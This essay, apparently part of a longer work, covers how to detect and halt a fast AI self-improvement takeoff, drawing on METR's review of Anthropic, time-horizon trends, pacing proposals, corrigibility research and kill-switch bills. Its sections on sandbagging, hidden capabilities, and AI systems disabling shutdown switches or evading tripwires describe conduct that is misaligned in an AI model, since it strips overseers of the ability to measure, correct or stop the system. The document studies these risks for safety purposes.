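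It is hard to say when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In February 2026, the company wrote that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that it had crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. In August it put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the August report, although most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research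 right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had crossed it by early November. She works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

A twofold speedup is difficult to detect with present methods. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range around METR's central estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3. If the relative uncertainty stayed the same, the central estimate would have to reach about three before the whole range lay above two. A company that insisted on clear proof would therefore not sound the alarm until the pace was about three times normal, even if its policy set the threshold at two. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure how to combine it.

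Sounding the alarm based on a forecast avoids the delay but makes the alarm harder to check. METR said Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing forecasts for future models, among other material. Outsiders therefore know that the company expects the doubling, but not which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

The largest difference from 2001 is that Yudkowsky's counter stops the system from improving itself, while Anthropic's threshold does not stop anything. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, when the threshold is met the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety aims. Zinner describes these goals as recording all critical AI development, using AI to watch for threats from human or artificial insiders, doing ambitious security research, and systematically testing its models'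 alignment. Anthropic also has stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone. It can pause development whenever it sees fit, but meeting the threshold does not oblige it to.

A binding limit may instead come from law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable. A legal speed limit would need a measure of speed that both the company and the regulator trusted, and the dispute over 1.97 suggests that they don't have one yet.

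### Time horizons and judgement

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

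The makers would look for a sudden shortening of the doubling time, since steady doubling would not set off an alarm. Small changes are hard to interpret. The doubling time on METR's original chart was four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), so the recent fall to 3.6 months is a drop of a tenth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in several ways, allowing for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, and found that the doubling time moved by less than a tenth each time. The recent change is thus barely larger than a different choice of method could produce.

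The horizons themselves are less certain. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. An alarm set at a particular horizon, such as 100 hours, could therefore go off much too early or too late.

A jump in the horizon can also exaggerate how much a model has improved. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people from 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for AI. A slight improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger gain in ability. If difficulty levels off again among the longer tasks, a modest improvement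 could look like the start of a takeoff.

Tests that are too easy cause the opposite error. In January 2026 METR (2026) acknowledged that its test set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. Once a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score can hardly rise, however fast the model improves. METR has since added harder tasks, but when a system is about to become much more capable, people need to have written the tests for it before they know what it can do.

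The time horizon also leaves out much of what a takeoff would require. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where training is easier because a computer can check the answers. Research also involves deciding what is worth trying. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

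Tests of judgement like these, and Owen and Bye's test of invention, come closer than time horizons to measuring the quality of improvements, which the 2001 counter misses. A lab could run them on each new model before using it for research. A takeoff would probably begin in a model that its developer had not released, so these results would be more useful to the plan than METR's published time horizons, which cover public models.

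### Systems that hide what they can do

A test score is a poor alarm if the system can influence it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual or perform below its ability, and either would lead its makers to underestimate the danger.

Current models sometimes remark that a task looks like a test. Such a remark makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model changed its behaviour. A model may also notice that a task looks like a test without saying so.

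Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. If a model did research tasks just badly enough to stay below a threshold, it would look only a little weaker than it was. Its makers could not easily tell this from unintentional failure, because a low score has many ordinary causes.

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It acknowledges, among other limitations of its analysis, that these capabilities may be stronger and awareness of tests more widespread than it believes, and that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models get larger. Any of these would delay an alarm, and a sudden change could do so without any deception.

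The makers can base the alarm on things that a system would find hard to fake, rather than on its performance in a test. Separate machines that the system cannot alter can record computing time, changes to code and network traffic. But a system that learned to use the same computing power more cleverly might leave very little trace in these records, so the makers would still have to test what it can do.

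## Working out the time between the alarm and danger

The makers have to let the system run long enough to have a takeoff to study, but if they wait too long, it may be able to prevent them from stopping it. The alarm has to go off between those two points, early enough to leave people time to act.

The plan works only if the window, the time from the alarm to the dangerous level, is longer than the response time. The plan sets the dangerous level at transhuman, but a system could become able to resist a shutdown before that, for instance if it were excellent at breaking into computers but mediocre at most other things. The makers should plan for whichever of these two levels the system would reach first.

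### Where the response time goes

Someone has to notice the alarm and check that it isn't a fault or a harmless burst. Someone with the authority to stop the system then has to decide to do so. A person or a machine has to carry out the order, and the makers have to wait until every copy has halted and they have stored the state they want to study. Each step starts only after the one before it ends, so the times add up.

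For one researcher with one computer, the whole sequence might take a few minutes. A large company takes much longer, and checking could be the slowest step. After 11 weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace.

The makers can save most of this time by deciding in advance when to shut the system down. If a program triggers the shutdown by itself, nobody has to wake up, check anything or hold a meeting. But the program also shuts the system down for every false alarm.

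They should also allow for a shutdown that takes longer than they expect. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes this point about a policy that makes a company halt development if outside auditors find its safety argument unconvincing. He compares the policy to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find the brakes weaker than expected. Nobody has ever stopped a takeoff, so any estimate of the response time is partly a guess.

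### Steady doubling

Suppose the system's capability doubles at regular intervals. Let d be the doubling time, a the capability when the alarm goes off and b the dangerous level. The window is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings between a and b:

t = d × log₂(b/a)

If the dangerous level is eight times the alarm level, the system has to double three times to reach it. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's recent figure for time horizons, that takes 10.8 months, which is enough time for investigations, arguments and board meetings. With a doubling time of one hour, it takes three hours, and the right people might not be reachable by phone in that time.

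The formula also shows how much time the makers lose if they are wrong about b. If the system becomes dangerous at twice the alarm level instead of eight times, they have one doubling instead of three, which is 3.6 months in the slow case and one hour in the fast one.

These figures are only illustrations, because researchers have no agreed scale of capability, and a different test might show a different pattern of growth for the same system. On METR's scale, a model that improved eightfold from 27 hours would complete, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person 216 hours, or more than five weeks of full-time work, but nobody knows whether such a model could resist a shutdown.

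### Growth that speeds itself up

Steady doubling may be the wrong assumption for strong self-improvement, because a better improver may also work faster. A simple alternative is

dx/dt = kx²

Here x is capability and k is a constant. The percentage growth rate is kx, so it rises with capability, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating from a to b gives the window:

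t = (1/k)(1/a − 1/b)

Suppose that at x = 1 the system is growing at a rate that would double it in 3.6 months if it held steady. Then k is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 3.6, or about 0.193 a month. Going from 2 to 16, the same eightfold rise as before, takes about 2.3 months. The first doubling takes 1.3 months, the second about 20 days and the third about 10. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, about 2.5 months, would have been longer than the whole window.

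A team could easily overestimate the time between the alarm and danger. At x = 2 the system's current doubling time is 1.8 months. A team that measured this correctly but assumed it would stay the same would expect to have 5.4 months, more than twice the real time.

Taken literally, the formula has capability reaching infinity about 2.6 months after x = 2. No real system could do that, so the formula must fail at some point, perhaps well before x reaches 16. But while it holds, the exact dangerous level, b, hardly matters, because raising it from 16 to a million adds only ten days.

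An earlier alarm helps much more. Under this kind of growth, the system takes as long to go from half the alarm level to the alarm level as it does to go from the alarm level to infinity. Halving the alarm level therefore at least doubles the window. In the example, an alarm at 1 gives 4.9 months instead of 2.3. Under steady doubling, halving the alarm level adds only one doubling time. In both cases, an earlier alarm also means more false alarms and gives the makers a less advanced system to study.

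### A night with the counter

Yudkowsky's improvements counter shows what these curves mean for someone on duty. Suppose the program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, or about 42 an hour. One evening it runs at that rate for an hour, then doubles its rate at the start of each following hour.

After a little less than eight hours, the count passes 10,000 and triggers the first notice to the programmers. After about ten hours it reaches 50,000, and the program should stop improving itself. By then it is making nearly 12 improvements a second. If the program ignores the pause, it makes another 1,000 improvements in under a minute and a half, and the count reaches the shutdown threshold. Another 50 improvements take about four seconds and trigger the emergency shutdown.

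People can therefore help only in the two and a quarter hours or so between the first notice and the pause, and only if somebody is awake. After that, code has to do everything. If the code failed and the programmers arrived eight hours after the 50,000th improvement, the system would have made about 12.8 million improvements, or 35 years of normal work.

Lowering the pause threshold to 25,000 would stop the program only one hour earlier, because the rate doubles every hour. The makers would gain far more by making sure the pause works.

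The count doesn't measure capability, so the makers can't work out from any of this how dangerous the program is after 50,000 changes. It might still be harmless after 12.8 million, or it might have become dangerous before the first notice.

### How fast a takeoff might be

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, sorted takeoffs by speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He measured the time from about human-level AI to superintelligence, so the time between the alarm and danger would be only part of each.

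In a slow takeoff, governments and companies would have time to try one response, see it fail and try another, so an emergency shutdown would hardly matter. In a moderate takeoff, people would have time to carry out the plan's steps themselves, though a company that took months to confirm the alarm could still act too late. In a fast takeoff, people would have to rely on whatever they had set up beforehand. The plan's hard takeoff, which lasts hours to weeks, covers most of Bostrom's fast range and extends slightly past it.

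Bostrom thought that a takeoff, if one came, would probably be explosive. In his model, a system's rate of improvement equals the skilled effort going into improving it (optimization power) divided by how hard it is to improve (recalcitrance). Suppose the system does all the work on itself, so that the effort grows in proportion to its capability. If recalcitrance stays constant, capability doubles at regular intervals. If recalcitrance halves every time capability doubles, capability follows the x² curve. The ratio clarifies what people disagree about, but it doesn't give values for either quantity. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, which cites Bostrom's chapter, concludes that the field still needs a deeper model of the process.

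Yudkowsky expects a fast takeoff because computers work in very short steps. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he estimates that a processor running at two billion cycles a second carries out about 10¹⁵ operations in a row in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considers this whole range narrow. He adds that his main argument would still hold if the takeoff took two years rather than one week.

That may be true of his argument, which is about whether an AI with bad goals ends up in control. But the difference matters a lot for the plan, because in two years the makers could rehearse the shutdown, find out that it failed and build another, while in one week they would have to get it right the first time.

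The same essay describes a deadline that might come before the transhuman stage. Yudkowsky expects a badly designed AI to begin by improving itself haphazardly, and its values may drift in the process. Once it can make changes that it knows will preserve its values, they are fixed for good. Makers who saved the system after that point could still study it, but might find it much harder to repair.

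### Better software on the same hardware

Recent work often concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own progress by improving algorithms, without waiting for more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue that this could happen once AI automates AI research. Better AI would do more research, which would improve AI further, and this feedback could overcome diminishing returns, where each further improvement tends to take more work.

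Whether the feedback outpaces diminishing returns to research depends on r, the number of times software doubles in capability each time the total research done on it doubles. Capability is therefore proportional to total research raised to the power r. If AI does all the research, and an AI that is twice as capable does it twice as fast, total research grows at a rate proportional to capability. Capability then grows at a rate proportional to capability raised to the power 2 − 1/r.

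The table gives the time the system takes to grow from 2 to 16 for several values of r. In every row the system grows equally fast at x = 1, with the same k as before.

| r | Growth | Time from 2 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | dx/dt = k | About 6 years |
| 1 | dx/dt = kx | 10.8 months |
| 2 | dx/dt = kx^1.5 | 4.7 months |
| Very large | dx/dt = kx², nearly | 2.3 months |

If r is below 1, diminishing returns make each doubling take longer than the last. At exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time, and above 1, each is faster than the last. Eth and Davidson conclude, in effect, that r could well be above 1. But the time between the alarm and danger also depends on how far above 1 it is, and here the difference between an r of 1 and an r of 2 changes that time by six months.

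The model leaves out experiments. Researchers usually have to test an idea by training something, which takes computing power and time. A million AI researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for results. If growth follows the x² curve but testing makes every doubling take at least a month, the three doublings from 2 to 16 take 1.3 months, one month and one month, for a total of 3.3 months instead of 2.3. If every doubling takes at least two months, the total is six months.

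Experiments therefore slow growth most at the end, when the simple formula predicts the fastest growth. This is the best reason to doubt that the last doublings would be as short as the formula implies. But AI may also find quicker experiments, or get better at guessing which ones to run, which would reduce the minimum time too. Nobody has seen enough of this kind of growth to know which effect is stronger.

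Forecasts have also been changing quickly. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a very fast takeoff. On November 10, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's finding about Anthropic. The forecasters calculated that AI was making progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it would be otherwise, a speedup that came five months earlier than in their scenario. They all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress. By this they mean that a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the world's best human team without any AI. Before METR's estimate, the group member who expected the fastest progress had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

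That is a large change to base on one uncertain estimate. It may well be justified, but a team that had planned its shutdown around the earlier forecast would suddenly have lost more than a year of preparation time.

### What a delay buys

Slowing down is the obvious way to get more time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Two months later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off a training run.

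*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement that Anthropic delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

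The AI Futures Project then estimated how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a median of two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

The main reason is that Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better algorithms, with help from the models they already have. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, calls this an algorithmic overhang. Better methods accumulate during the delay, and the developer uses all of them when training resumes, so the delayed model is better than it would have been on time.

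The company loses only the new model's help for six weeks. If the new model would let researchers work 6% faster than the old one does, going without it for that long would set research back by two and a half days. The AI Futures Project's model is much more detailed, but a small difference between successive AI models would produce a result of that size.

The delay may set Anthropic back even less than that. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement to hide that it was racing ahead, someone inside the company would probably expose it.

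A delay before the alarm, even a long one, also does little for the plan. The system reaches both the alarm and the dangerous level later, but it takes as long as before to get from one to the other. To lengthen that time, the makers have to slow growth between the two points.

Amodei's proposed speed limit would make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Because the wait applies to every new frontier model, the rule could keep slowing a developer throughout a takeoff.

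Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. The time between these two milestones would therefore grow by roughly one and a half to three months. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, would postpone the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four. Lifland stresses that the figures for the longer wait are very uncertain. They also rest on the generous assumptions that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

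Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's takeoff model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. Both delays are longer than a single wait because the waits recur. They are still modest because researchers can use the best model that has already finished its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not delay superintelligence by that long.

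Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait almost worthless. He compares Amodei's offer to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumes there are six more generations of models between the start of runaway self-improvement and the level he fears. Six 14-day waits come to 84 days, which is more than twice Gould and Bostock's estimate.

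These estimates measure only when dangerous capabilities arrive, so they leave out the better security Anthropic also wanted in place before it trained the next model. If the company uses the six weeks well, it could be better prepared when the model arrives, even if the delay postpones danger by only three days. A team following the plan could use such a pause to test its shutdown and shorten its response time, but it would have to move people from other work, because the delay adds almost nothing to the total time available.

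A company could postpone danger by a full six weeks only if it stopped its research as well as its training, and its rivals did the same. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. Amodei says that lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

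## Slowing the system and shutting it down from outside

After an alarm, the makers want the mildest response that will work, and they need to find out quickly if it has failed. The staged thresholds of the 2001 improvements counter serve both purposes.

### Pause, shutdown, emergency shutdown

The counter pauses self-improvement at 50,000 improvements, triggers a save-and-shutdown at 51,000 and forces a shutdown at 51,050. Yudkowsky first considered a simpler version, in which the program saved its state and shut down at 50,000, but he rejected this as too extreme.

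He preferred to keep the system awake, mainly because it could then help. It could describe its changes, run tests and listen to an explanation of why it should slow down. A false alarm would also be less disruptive, because the AI could carry on with its ordinary work while the programmers investigated.

Programmers could also use the pause routinely, to make several coordinated changes without the program altering itself at the same time. This may matter more for safety than Yudkowsky noted, since programmers who use the pause every week would soon find out if it had stopped working.

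The drawback is that a system that is awake can still send messages, use its tools or pretend to have stopped improving. Yudkowsky could accept this because he was designing an AI that shared its makers' aims. Makers who aren't sure their system shares their aims could cut its outside connections when the pause begins. It could still answer their questions, but it could do much less with the extra time.

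The emergency code in the 2001 design is part of the program, so an AI that can rewrite the program can change that code too. For a fully external shutdown, the makers would need a second counter on a separate machine that controls the power supply.

Cutting the power could destroy whatever the system hadn't saved, and the later steps of the plan need a saved copy. The makers could save the system's state at regular intervals, but the latest copy would always be slightly out of date. At 12 improvements a second, about the rate at which the doubling program in the earlier example reached 50,000, a copy ten minutes old would lack about 7,000 improvements. Those may be the ones the makers most want to study.

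### Making the system want to stop

Yudkowsky wanted a more mature AI to adopt the pause and the ordinary shutdown as its own goals, based on its belief that it is fallible. An AI built on his principles wants to improve because it expects a better version of itself to do more good. In his example, each further step of growth has a value of +1,000 to the AI. That value falls to −100 after 50,000 improvements without guidance from the programmers, and to −10,000 after 51,000.

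At a penalty of −100, the AI stops everything it was doing only for long-term growth and calls the programmers. It might also prepare a short report on how many improvements it made and how quickly. The penalty is small enough that it tolerates a little learning as a side effect of useful work. At −10,000, hardly anything could justify another step, so it goes into stasis until the programmers arrive.

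The penalties apply only to further growth. If the AI also put a negative value on its past improvements, it might try to undo them all and return to its earliest state.

An AI with this goal could catch improvements that the counter misses, since the counter only tracks what its programmers thought to count. If the AI understood that its growth was supposed to keep pace with guidance, it could notice improvements piling up in an uncounted part of itself and tell the programmers.

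The AI also has to believe it can't replace the programmers' guidance with its own guess at what they would say. Otherwise it could imagine their approval and continue without consulting them. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to regard such guesses as too uncertain to rely on, and to know that the programmers might need to change its source code as well as talk to it.

An AI's agreement to pause seems most useful when the AI is moderately mature, meaning it can accept a programmer's reason for pausing but couldn't have worked it out alone. Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to work out the reason itself would usually have goals sound enough to survive a fast takeoff without a pause.

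### The Bayesian Boundary

An agreed delay gives the programmers time to tell the AI something it doesn't know. In probability theory, a message carries less information the more the listener expected it. If an AI thinks there is a 50% chance that its programmers will tell it to stop, being told to stop gives it one bit of information. If it was already 99.9% sure they would, the same instruction gives it about 0.0014 bits.

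Yudkowsky's Bayesian Boundary is the point at which everything the programmers could say has become this predictable. He thought an AI could reach it without being omniscient, but would need to understand people well enough to follow the few hundred or few thousand interacting parts that make up a high-level description of a human mind. He added that anyone who considers this impossible need not worry about the boundary.

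An AI past the boundary might still do what its programmers want. If it can tell that they would ask for a change, with good reason, it can make the change before they ask. But it gains nothing by waiting, so there is no longer a case for an agreed delay.

The AI could predict its programmers perfectly and still have a fault that none of them had noticed. Yudkowsky was especially worried about faults in the structure of its goals, because an AI that has no way to represent such a fault can't correct it, no matter how much advice it receives or predicts. He wanted the programmers to get the structure right while they could still change it from outside.

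Delay may remain useful for longer than he suggests, even for some time after conversation has become useless. Programmers given six months to study an AI will run experiments and learn things they don't know today. To make their work unnecessary, the AI would have to predict the results of their research, which is much harder than predicting what they would say this afternoon.

A young AI might also think it had crossed the boundary when it hadn't. Yudkowsky expected an AI to underestimate itself as often as it overestimated itself, since it would lack the human bias towards overconfidence. He thought a rule to wait and make sure would cover the remaining risk. Today's language models learn from human writing, so they may have picked up some of that overconfidence.

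Yudkowsky thinks only a transhuman AI could predict people this well, and the plan aims to stop the system before it reaches that stage. If he is right, the system won't be clever enough to defeat an agreed delay as long as the plan stays on schedule. But it needs far less insight to predict that its makers are about to switch it off.

### Reasons to prevent a shutdown

A maturing AI may remove a shutdown mechanism on purpose as well as by mistake. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if someone switches it off first, so it has a reason to disable the switch, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. Russell thinks the same holds for almost any definite objective.

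Suppose a system values finishing its task at 100 and estimates a 10% chance that someone will shut it down first. Disabling the switch is then worth 10 to it. A weak system would have to spend effort worth far more than 10 to it, and would probably fail. As the system gets better at hacking or persuasion, the effort required falls while the benefit stays at 10, so at some point the system gains by disabling the switch.

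According to Conitzer, the idea that advanced AI may resist shutdown already has some experimental support.

### The off-switch game

In the coffee example, the machine is certain about what it should do. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, studied a less certain machine in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot's goal is to do what a particular person wants, but it is uncertain exactly what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

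Suppose the action has an 80% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, and the person reliably allows good actions and stops bad ones, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot therefore does better by leaving the switch alone. It treats the person's decision as evidence about what the person wants, and disabling the switch would discard that evidence.

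This result depends on how reliable the person is. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should wait only if the person is wrong less than a third of the time. This limit on the error rate gets much lower as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a reliable person | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
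|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% confident in an action should overrule a person who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. In a takeoff, the action might be to continue self-improvement, and the person might have a few minutes to judge thousands of changes. Few people could be right 98% of the time in those conditions. If the delay from waiting for the person's advice does more harm than the advice does good, waiting isn't worthwhile even when the person is always right.

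The result also fails at the Bayesian Boundary. If the robot can predict the person's decision perfectly, it can do the good actions and skip the bad ones without asking. This is also worth 8, so the robot has no reason to keep the switch.

A robot can become more and more certain of something false if its designers left the person's real wishes out of the possibilities it considers. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) how such programming errors can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command.

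For this plan, though, the game's most serious limitation is its assumption that the robot has the same goal as the person. If a system has some other goal and values the action at +10, it loses 10 points when a person vetoes the action. The game gives designers a good reason to build systems that are uncertain about human wishes, but it is much less help in stopping a system whose goals came out wrong.

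### Keeping the switch through every rewrite

Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues looked for goals that would make an AI accept correction even if its designers had made mistakes. They called such an AI corrigible. In *Corrigibility* (2015), they studied the simple case of an AI with a shutdown button. The AI should do its normal job until someone presses the button, then halt. It should neither prevent nor cause the press, and any new AI it builds should obey the button too.

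These requirements are hard to combine. An AI that expects 100 points for finishing its job and 0 for halting will try to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If the designers raise the reward for halting to 150, the AI will try to get people to press the button. The designers could instead give the AI, when it halts, exactly as many points as it would otherwise have expected to earn, so that it gains nothing by preventing or causing a shutdown.

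But an AI that doesn't care whether anyone presses the button also has no reason to keep it working. It wouldn't give up anything it values to repair a broken button or to build one into its next version. A self-improving system may replace parts of itself thousands of times, and it could lose the button in any of those changes. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all their requirements, and they left the problem open.

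Orseau and Armstrong studied a narrower problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). An AI that learns from rewards may learn to avoid whatever it was doing when people interrupted it. In their example, a robot can sort boxes indoors or carry boxes in from outside, where it sometimes rains. Suppose the reward is 10 for a day of carrying and 6 for a day of sorting, but on half the carrying days people have to bring the robot in from the rain and it gets no reward. Carrying then averages only 5 a day, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort. By bringing it in, its owners have accidentally taught it to neglect the more valuable job.

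The solution is for the robot to learn as if the interruptions had never happened. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a common learning method, Q-learning, can already do this in the long run, and that a related method, Sarsa, can do it after a small change. Their proof concerns what a system learns from many interruptions, but the plan's shutdown might happen only once. A system that can plan ahead could also predict that a shutdown would interfere with its goals without ever experiencing one.

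### A system that wants to be switched off

Conitzer considers giving an AI the main goal of shutting itself down, which the designers make fairly hard to do, and a second goal of doing useful work. A weak AI can't reach the off switch, so it does the work. If the AI is much more capable than anyone expected, it reaches the switch and turns itself off. Conitzer credits the idea partly to earlier work by Martin and colleagues and by Goldstein and Robinson.

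He suggests putting the AI inside two barriers, or sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, with a simple, reliable shutdown button just outside it. The outer one is as strong as the designers can make it. Every ability that would worry the designers should give the AI a quick way to the button. For example, they could set up a public website that shuts the AI down when it visits. An AI that gained unrestricted internet access would then visit the site. To guard against manipulation, they could let the AI out of the inner sandbox for solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, as long as the puzzles were easier than manipulating a real person.

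This would suit the plan because nobody would have to notice an alarm or make a decision, so the response could be very fast. It would also help that the AI would be trying to trigger the tripwire, whereas makers normally have to worry that an AI will avoid one.

Conitzer calls the basic argument anything but watertight and raises many of the objections himself. The AI might destroy a great deal in the process of shutting down, or build other AIs to make sure it stays off. It might delay shutdown to prepare a more reliable plan. Designers can ask it to shut down quickly and without side effects, but they would have to specify this precisely, and training may give the AI a somewhat different goal than they intended. An AI trained to complete every task might put off its shutdown until it had finished the useful work.

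The designers also have to guess which abilities are dangerous. If they miss one, the AI could acquire it without getting closer to the button. For instance, the AI might learn to manipulate people while still unable to leave the inner sandbox. It would then have a dangerous ability and a strong reason to use it, since it would still want to be shut down.

People may be the weakest part of the scheme. An AI that keeps switching itself off earns its owners nothing, so they would be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and start it again. Conitzer warns that if they repeat this often enough, they will eventually have an AI that can do serious harm before it reaches the button. Similarly, he says that shutdowns ordered by people work only if those people can judge when to stop an AI and are willing to do so while still benefiting from it.

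The makers also intend to save the system and perhaps restart it in a box, which creates a further difficulty. If the AI knows this, it may not count being saved and shut down as success, and it might try to destroy the saved copy or make itself impossible to restart. The makers could define the goal as pressing the button once, whatever happens afterwards, but Conitzer points out that an AI with this goal might find a way to press the button without shutting down. His proposal seems better suited to makers who are willing to lose the system for good.

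### Who can order a stop

All these designs work only if whoever decides to stop the system can reach it. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't halt the copies that other people have downloaded.

The developer usually decides whether to slow or shut down a system. Governments have concentrated on released models, although a takeoff would probably begin in an unreleased one. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the Trump administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release.

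Yudkowsky did not want Congress to regulate any of this. He argued in 2001 that no law could guarantee a Friendly AI and still be objectively enforceable in court. He expected politicians to demand "unbreakable" restraints instead, and he considered such restraints unworkable. His argument is weaker against a law that only requires an off switch, because a company can demonstrate one to an inspector. The demonstration would show that the switch works on the current model, though perhaps not on a much more capable one.

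The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would be a law of this kind. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down. These steps are close to the stages of the 2001 design. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that could cause catastrophic harm.

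Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would probably miss the start of a takeoff. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that it covers only systems offered to third parties, and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill followed a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by an agent built on OpenAI's models, but that breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so it might not have counted as an incident. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and a hard takeoff could be over by then. They would have to pay up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

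The bill also concerns a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a risky action that the developer did not intend. But a company might well intend its AI to improve itself, and that process could become extremely fast before the AI did anything unintended.

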